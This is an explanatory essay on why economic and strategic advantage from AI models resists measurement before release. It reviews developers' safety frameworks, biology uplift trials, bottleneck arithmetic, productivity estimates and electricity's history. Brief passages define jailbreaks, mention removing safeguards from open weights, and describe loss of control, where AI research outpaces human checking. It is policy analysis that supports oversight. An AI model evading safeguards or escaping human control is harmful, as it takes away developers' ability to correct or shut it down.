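# Why economic and strategic advantage from AI models resists measurement before release

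## What is tested before a model is released

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of an AI model before anyone other than the developer and its chosen testers can use it. The largest developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, test mainly whether a new model would help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. They have far fewer tests for other effects that a government or an employer may care about just as much, such as whether the model will take over paid work, speed up research or give its owners power over their rivals. This is partly because developers have chosen to focus their safety policies on catastrophes, and partly because the other effects appear only after many people and organisations have used the model.

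### Closed and open release

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, the developer uses enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model.

In a closed release, the developer keeps the model file, and customers send requests to the developer's servers over the internet. This gives the developer a good deal of control after launch. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, lists possible safeguards that include monitoring, user verification, action against abusive accounts and the patching of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). If something goes badly wrong, the developer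 can also restrict the model to fewer customers or switch it off.

An open-weight release puts the model's weights on the internet, where anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and train them further without the developer seeing any of it. Google warns that releasing weights may allow people to remove the developer's safeguards. The developer can delete the download page but not the copies people have already made, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

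A developer can withdraw access to a closed model after release, but it can't undo what customers did with the model, and competitors may by then have trained their own models on its answers. If the weights are stolen, the thief can use the model as if it were open. The difference between closed and open release still matters a great deal for testing, because a developer can watch a closed model after release and correct a mistake, but has to get the judgement right before publishing weights. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reflects this difference by including a move from closed to open release among the changes after which the company would update its published risk report on a model.

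Before either kind of release, the developer's own staff usually use the model for a period, known as internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment is important for measurement because it is the only real use a developer can observe before the public has the model.

### Frameworks and thresholds

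A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023. It defined a series of capability levels, attached safeguards to each, and promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Other companies followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers. GovAI credits these policies with laying the groundwork for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

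Each policy centres on release thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer must add safeguards or may not release the model. Google, for example, tests a new model for specific threats before its first external deployment, giving it tools and extra computing time so that the results do not understate what it can do. Staff compare the results with an alert threshold, set a little below the level that would cause concern. If the model crosses the alert threshold, they assess how close the danger is and plan a response. If it reaches the level itself, they add safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release the model. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the levels is acceptable, so an effect for which Google has defined no level cannot delay release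 under it, although Google has other review processes.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to apply stronger safeguards.

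Thresholds differ in how firmly they bind, and companies revise them. OpenAI used to say that it would release no model above "medium" risk, but it dropped that position in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It was rewriting its rules again in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has moved further from its original promise. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

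The subjects of the thresholds have changed less. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's association, and its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging consensus on three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

The table below compares the frameworks as they stood in late 2026. OpenAI has two. It uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for its own decisions, and applied it to Astra after the rewrite began. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian law and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The row for the EU code uses the categories OpenAI adopted to satisfy that code.

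| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber | AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | None | Threshold | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked, as AI self-improvement | Not tracked |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Three tiers | Part of loss of control | Exploratory, no tiers |
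| Google, version 3.1 | Critical level, plus a lower one | Critical level | Two critical levels | Exploratory critical level |
| Meta, version 2 | Three outcomes | Three outcomes, including mass scams | Part of loss of control | None |
| EU code of practice | Covered | Covered | Part of loss of control | Covered |

"Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. AI research appears under that heading because a model could improve its successors faster than people can check them. A company may address a subject even where its cell is empty. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but its proposal for legislation (Anthropic, 2026) lists offensive cyber operations among the risks developers should have to test for. Recent test reports closely follow the frameworks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on CBRN, cyber,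 manipulation and loss of control, and Meta assessed its Muse Spark 1.1 model in the three domains of its own policy.

### Advantage, and where it has no threshold

An advantage here means a lasting gain in wealth or power relative to rivals that comes from having or using a model. It can take the form of labour substitution, where a model does work that people once did for pay; research acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up research, especially research on AI itself; or political leverage, the ability to change votes, policies or the conduct of states.

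None of the frameworks sets a threshold for labour substitution in general. The closest is part of the AI-research thresholds, where Anthropic and Google each consider whether a model could replace their own researchers at a comparable cost. They consider substitution in this one occupation only because those researchers develop AI.

Tests cover research acceleration better, but almost entirely within AI. Anthropic writes of automated research that could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" and gives energy, robotics and weapons development as examples alongside AI. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has told investors it "may imminently meet" its test for accelerated AI progress. A model reaches Google's acceleration level when it "has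 been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so no test of an unused model could detect that the level had been reached.

The manipulation column covers political leverage only in part, because persuading people is only one route to power. It has two exploratory entries and several blanks. No row has a threshold for the bargaining position of a state whose companies own the best models, or for other states' dependence on those models.

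The omissions follow from the rules companies use to choose what to track. Meta includes a harm in its framework only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to cause with existing tools unless general-purpose AI is also used, and either immediate or beyond remedy. A loss of jobs spread over ten years would fail this test however large it became. Meta acknowledges that some serious harms unfold gradually and leaves those to other processes. OpenAI applies a similar list, which requires that the danger be measurable, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

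There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because these policies exist to prevent catastrophes, and a threshold based on economic usefulness would flag models for what customers pay for. A productivity gain for one firm may also be a loss for its competitor and a benefit to the public. Still, a government deciding whether to welcome an open-weight release would want to know about these gains and losses, and it would learn little about them from a clean result under every framework in the table.

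### What a measurement before release needs

To measure one of these advantages in a finished model before release, a developer would need a defined outcome, a comparison group, a measurement period that ends before the release decision, and a result that would stay the same once everyone has the model. Tests of misuse meet these conditions well enough to be useful, and the frameworks show how they do so.

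OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It then works back from that outcome to something testable, such as whether a person with basic technical training could create a known biological threat with the model's help. Labour substitution, by contrast, has no natural unit. It could be measured by tasks completed by a model, hours saved, jobs cut or wages lost, but these need not move together, since a firm may automate a third of a job's tasks without laying anyone off.

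A comparison group shows how much of a result is due to the model. The biology trials use one to measure misuse uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other tools such as the internet. Developers often set the baseline in the past. Google compares with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI, for its middle biological tier, compares with the tools available in 2021. A past baseline makes sense for measuring how much riskier the world has become, but it would mislead anyone studying advantage. A company that is faster than it was in 2021 gains nothing over its rivals if they have sped up as much. The developer also cannot set aside a second economy, in which nobody gets the model, as a comparison group.

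Time is an even plainer obstacle. A tester can find out in hours whether a model exploits a piece of software, but firms take years to reorganise around a new tool. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), therefore separates technical capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates themselves deserve little trust, because they were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and the wording of such questions is known to shift the answers. But the survey does illustrate how long a gap people can expect between a capability and its economic use.

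A test result also has to hold once everyone has the model. Instructions for making a toxin remain dangerous however many people have them. Cyber results are less stable, and Google takes account of the chance that defenders will also automate and that society will adapt. Advantage is harder still to test because it is by definition relative to competitors. If one law firm can draft contracts at half the cost, it can undercut the others and keep part of the saving as profit. Once every firm has the same model, competition may pass most of the saving to clients. Even an accurate measurement of drafting time at the first firm could therefore mislead evaluators about who would benefit financially after release.

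The tested system may also change later. Google expects research acceleration to come from models integrated with workflows, not from the model alone. OpenAI treats a one-off measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later improve its performance. If the weights are open, outsiders can keep making those improvements for years after the developer finishes testing.

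These obstacles affect some kinds of advantage more than others. A developer can observe its own researchers working with a model before release, and an experimenter can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but neither can reproduce a labour market or an election. How many of the four conditions can labour substitution, research acceleration and political leverage each meet before release?

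## How controlled trials measure misuse uplift

Misuse uplift comes closer to meeting all four conditions than any kind of advantage does, and researchers measure it with randomised controlled trials, a method from medicine. They randomly assign volunteers to a group that gets a treatment or a control group that does not. The two groups should then be similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from the treatment. In an uplift trial, the treatment is access to an AI model.

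### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind in biology took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, wanted to know whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

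The team recruited adults from the Boston area who had two weeks or less of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before an independent statistician assigned 77 people to the internet plus models and 76 to the internet alone.

The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The control group could search the web and watch videos, but the network blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Neither group could ask outsiders for help. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks. They received goals but no instructions. Three tasks formed the core of the workflow: growing human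 cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Participants knew which group they were in because there is no placebo for a chatbot, but the scientists judging their samples did not know. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the groups together before assessment. The team registered its main outcome before the trial began, so it could not later choose whichever result looked best.

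That outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, the model group would still do at least this well about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gave no evidence that models helped people complete all three tasks, but it did not show that they were useless either. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times it.

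The separate tasks looked better for the models, which were ahead on four out of five:

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The difference for growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended almost every session.

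Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got before they failed. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the model group. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to models helped people progress. These are probabilities of any benefit, however small, and they deserve less weight than the main outcome because they come from exploratory analyses. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For these models and users, a modest benefit therefore seems likely and a very large one unlikely.

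For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result before it was known, and most expected more than the trial found. The median forecast was 12% for the control group and 27% for the model group. The 17 virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. This is a good reason to run trials, because asking experts instead would have given a much more alarming answer.

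### Results on a computer and in another laboratory

A study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found a far larger effect when novices worked only on computers. The study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had science backgrounds, and each worked in only one condition.

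Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models as without them, rising from roughly 5% to over 17%. They describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio: the ratio of right to wrong answers with models, divided by the same ratio without them. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible.

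Models made no clear difference on one set, where every participant received the key scientific paper at the start. Much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding the right information, although that set had other flaws, including a missing section of the instructions. The models also often did better alone than with a novice. On one set of molecular biology questions, they scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. An uplift trial therefore measures the model and its user together, and it can miss much of what the model can do if the user handles it poorly.

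The third study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the model group completed the work. With only ten people, a gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur by chance about one time in four even if the model had no effect. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference.

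The pilot is more useful as a record of how people work with AI. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on observing such failures, because people and laboratories vary too much for small trials to determine whether uplift exists.

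### Why a trial can come before release

Developers already run small uplift trials before release. Anthropic tested novices with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and the results contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic also included two biology uplift trials in its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers make this testing routine, with benchmarks as an early warning and human studies for the most serious scenarios.

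These trials are possible mainly because one person's success does not depend on who else has the model. For example, the cells a participant is growing are not affected by whether the person in the next room has a chatbot. Statisticians call this condition "no interference", and it lets them use a trial of a few dozen people to estimate what would happen if everyone had the model. To protect this condition, Active Site put the two groups in separate rooms and blocked messages.

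The outcome is also well defined. A machine can count living cells or read a DNA sequence, and the team can set the passing score before anyone starts. Finally, the team learns within weeks whether participants succeeded. A developer could delay a release for an eight-week trial, but waiting for an economy to reorganise would mean never releasing the model.

### How measurable is misuse?

Even under these favourable conditions, the tests give conflicting results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat experts on tasks that combine biology with software. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for distinguishing between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison,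 Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of their tasks are no longer informative, though a harder group of tasks still is.

The computer study and the laboratory trial both relied on models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between their results. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching a technique is more useful than reading about it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also distinguishes access to information from skill in the laboratory.

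But bad advice from the models also contributed to the failures. In the DNA task, 60 people in the model group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so the rest seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, which makes the success rate at the manual stage 41% (12 of 29). Many of the others had already gone wrong at a step they could do entirely on a computer, where the models often misled them.

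Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters predicted that if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, 7% of the participants given a model would succeed. The reanalysis is a reason to think this forecast is too low.

Trials are also hard to interpret when few participants succeed. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but only nine people succeeded, so one or two lucky participants could change the result. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By the team's planning formula, a 90% chance would require more than 400 people in each group. Counting intermediate steps gives researchers more data, but a person who completes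 most of the steps has still not made a virus.

Even if participants completed every task, the result would only be a proxy for harm, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, against 5% without. That hypothetical result raised the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

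Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with a few years of training can ask better questions, notice a wrong answer and use a model to fill a particular gap in their knowledge, so models may make trained people dangerous well before they make novices dangerous. But there are far more novices, and they are easier to study. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR that trials with experts would be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

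Time is the main practical limit on these trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while Righetti estimates that companies have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The team added two new models to the treatment partway through, but it published six months after the last session, and by then the result applied to an older generation of AI.

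Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. As he acknowledges, this does not work for irreversible releases, so it cannot protect against a mistake with open weights. That is unfortunate, because a trial without safety classifiers resembles an open-weight release more than a normal commercial product.

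### Differences of degree and of kind

Misuse is therefore only partly measurable before release, and on some conditions for measurement it differs from economic and strategic advantage only in degree. An eight-week trial already strains a release schedule, and a study of how firms reorganise would strain it much more. Defining the outcome is hard in both cases, though counting living cells is easier than measuring a gain in national power. Randomisation also works for other subjects. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked on the same research problem with one of two models chosen at random, and other experimenters have randomised conversations meant to change political opinions.

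When participants compete, a controlled trial can give a misleading measure of economic advantage. For example, an experimenter might give a model to 77 freelance translators, leave another 76 with only the internet, and let them all bid for the same contracts. The translators with the model may take work from the others, so their income would rise sharply even if the total amount of work stayed the same. That rise may disappear once all 153 have the model. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. To avoid it, the experimenter would have to randomise whole markets, giving the model to everyone in some and nobody in others, which would in effect mean releasing it.

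## How a capability becomes an economic or strategic advantage

Doing a task well in a test is a model's first step toward giving anyone an advantage. Someone then has to get it to do the task reliably, people have to start using it, and their employer usually has to rearrange the work before the employer produces more or spends less. The employer gains on its rivals only if they haven't done the same. A test of the model alone shows whether it can do the task and, partly, whether it can do so reliably.

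In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a theory in which AI's effects depend on a chain of four stages: developing models, making products with them, individuals learning to use those products, and organisations and laws changing to suit them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In a talk based on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warned that we can't tell from model evaluations whether products are useful.

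### From a task to reliable work

Suppose an insurance company is considering a model to read claims and draft decisions. In tests, the model gets 90% of claims right. How useful that is depends on which claims it gets wrong. If it fails only on flood damage, the company can send those claims to its staff and leave the rest to the model. If its errors are unpredictable, someone has to check every claim.

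The two cases have the same accuracy but different reliability. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their coauthors have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because it lags behind.

The time spent checking the model's work matters just as much. Say staff take an hour to process a claim by hand and 10 minutes to check one the model has processed, and they redo the 10% that are wrong. The average claim then takes 16 minutes of staff time, almost a fourfold improvement. But if the checker has to reread the whole file, which takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 51 minutes and most of the improvement is lost. Both averages assume that the checker catches every mistake. A tester can measure the model's error rate, but how long an error takes to find, and how much a missed one costs, depend on the customer's business.

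Reliability matters more in long jobs because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the job without a mistake 67% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 90%. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps can therefore determine whether a company can hand the job over to the model.

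### Bottlenecks

Suppose the model is perfectly reliable but can do only part of a job. Let *s* be the share of the job's time that this part used to take, and *k* the number of times faster it now goes. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so the job as a whole speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

The part of a job that a model doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. For example, a model might speed up seven hours of a ten-hour job tenfold. Those seven hours shrink to 42 minutes, but the other three hours remain, so the job takes 3.7 hours and goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the model did its part instantly, the job would still take three hours, or go about 3.3 times as fast.

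| Share of the job affected (*s*) | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When a model can do 70% of a job, making it ten times faster adds little to the overall speed. Extending its reach to 90% of the job nearly doubles that speed. Most tests measure how well a model does the tasks in the test, which is little evidence of how much of a real job those tasks make up. The table also shows that the biggest gains come when a model takes over the last few parts of a job, which is a reason not to extrapolate from small effects in the past.

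The formula is a simplification because it holds the mix of work fixed, and people often do more of a task once it takes less time. It also counts only working time, though many delays are spent waiting. If the insurer's customers wait ten days for a builder's estimate, they will hardly notice that the letter took a minute to write. In AI research, the slow part may be running the experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find AI speeding up parts of a workflow that are unlikely to be bottlenecks. Earlier technology has already made those parts efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints slow the rest. They draw this observation from their own work and don't quantify it, but it would explain why a large gain on a task so often becomes a small gain on a job.

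### From availability to use

A capability has no economic effect until someone uses it. Lee (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes the tasks AI can do from the tasks people give it, and argues that researchers should predict the two separately. Use depends partly on price, access to data, managers' beliefs and workers' willingness.

The gap between what models could do and what they are used for looks large. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate workers using a chatbot for tasks from across the US economy, and to estimate the time they would save. In 47% of occupations, workers could save substantial time on at least half of their tasks. But Anthropic's figures showed little use of its Claude models for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from limits inherent in a chatbot, such as its inability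 to do physical work, the main obstacles to further savings were privacy and companies' proprietary systems. The 79% figure probably overstates the unused potential, since workers may use other companies' models and the simulation may exaggerate the savings, but measurement error is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In 2025, GPT-5 added a switch that chose the right model automatically, and use rose dramatically. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between models and products, because the capability was already available. It is also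 slight evidence against their view that diffusion is slow, since use rose as soon as OpenAI redesigned the product.

Counts of users can overstate how widely a particular capability is used. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

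The firms that adopt a tool early are also unusual. As Lee notes, firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest constraints, so early adopters' results are a poor guide to what other firms would get.

### From tasks to national output

In economics, Hulten's theorem holds that when one part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises by that improvement multiplied by the part's size relative to the economy. If haircuts make up 1% of the economy and hairdressers become 10% more productive, the whole economy becomes 0.1% more productive. The theorem is exact only for small changes in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

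The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu used a version of it to estimate what AI would add over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving on each. His calculation goes as follows:

1. Tasks that language models could affect make up about 19.9% of the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
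3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of such a task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
4. The gain in productivity is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07% a year in total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments used easy-to-learn tasks, and AI may save less on tasks where success depends on context and is hard to define.

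The second step, the adoption term, has the weakest support. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology with different costs. The table below varies the 23% while keeping the 19.9% fixed. The last column replaces Acemoglu's cost saving with 40%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Share of affected tasks for which firms use AI | Ten-year gain with a 14.4% saving | Ten-year gain with a 40% saving |
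|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

The same model, with the same test scores, could belong in any row of the table. Testing it can't narrow this down much, because the adoption term describes firms. The cost saving does depend on the model. Acemoglu took his figure from experiments with models that are now several years old, so there is a good case for assuming a larger saving, further to the right in the table. Better models would also affect more than 19.9% of the economy.

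Acemoglu's critics think his estimate is much too low. His first draft put the productivity gain from AI at 0.71% over the decade. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, contrasted this with a rise of 0.71 percentage points, which it called plausible. If that rise were in the annual growth rate, it would add up to about 7% in ten years, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he set aside the most important channels. It argues that AI could double the rate of productivity growth merely by letting more fields of research make advances with computing power.

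This objection matters more than disagreement about the adoption term. Acemoglu's formula gives a one-off gain, in which a task becomes cheaper and output settles at a higher level, whereas faster research would raise output again every year. Wan and colleagues quote Acemoglu's forecast that total output will rise by 0.9% to 1.6% over a decade, alongside a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could bring sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year. Over ten years, Amodei's range would multiply output by between 2.6 and 6.2. Wider use of chatbots in offices can't explain the gap between the two forecasts. The larger one requires AI to speed up invention itself, and Acemoglu's calculation provides no evidence either way on whether it will.

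### The delay while firms reorganise

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took decades to pay off. Engineers already had electric motors in the nineteenth century. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that the productivity of American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about 30 years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industrial groups.

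In a factory run on steam or water, a central source of power turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, owners mostly attached electric motors to the existing shafts, so each motor drove a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them, so firms could build light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

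Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and replacing them would have lost money. Power from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, as a favourable climate for investment let firms build new plants.

David and Wright also credit changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years before. Employers became more selective in hiring and kept workers for longer, which suited the new factories. An engineer testing a motor in 1900 could have measured its power and efficiency very accurately, but could not have used those measurements to predict changes in immigration law.

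Gains also appear late because of what the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Imagine a company whose 100 employees make 100 units a week. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the process and retrain the others. Output falls to 90 units a week while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The better process they are building is valuable, but it doesn't count as output in the accounts. When the ten return and the company makes 130 units a week, measured productivity jumps. On a graph, the dip followed by the rise looks like a J.

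A dip in productivity after firms adopt AI is therefore compatible with both a transformative technology and a useless one. Sarma and colleagues note that the lack of an effect on national statistics so far is what one would expect from the history of electricity, and that it fits slow integration equally well. The J-curve is a weak argument on its own because it could also be used to defend a disappointing product. To tell the two cases apart early, researchers would need to measure the investment directly, for example by counting the hours staff spend redesigning their work.

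### Could AI agents shorten the delay?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow and gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly. The barriers they emphasise lie outside the technology, so a better model doesn't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the downsides of not modernising it are obvious. They add that a new model, whether disappointing or impressive, shouldn't change anyone's mind about their thesis. They also point to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects much faster change. They write that his 2021 predictions about AI technology proved "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, as he has conceded. One forecaster's record is thin evidence, but it does illustrate that someone can predict capabilities accurately and still misjudge their effects.

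The opposing view is that AI differs crucially from electricity, because a motor could not redesign the factory. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that sufficiently capable systems would adapt to an organisation as it is, learn on the job and solve problems with their own deployment. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, often with little supervision. An agent that reads email, attends meetings and uses the company's existing software might need little more reorganisation than a new employee does, and firms already know how to take on employees.

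People currently do part of the work of integration. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their needs. If agents could do those engineers' jobs, this barrier would shrink as capabilities improved, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Agents would also help new companies, which have no old routines to change. In the 1920s, much of the gain from electricity came through new plants. Similarly, a new insurer that ran on agents from the start could take customers from an older one that was still deciding how to use them.

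Other barriers would remain. An agent might learn the insurer's claims software in an afternoon, but it can't authorize its own access to medical records or waive a regulator's requirement that a person sign each refusal. The delay will probably shrink most in office work that is lightly regulated and easy for new firms to enter, and least where the law requires a person to take responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

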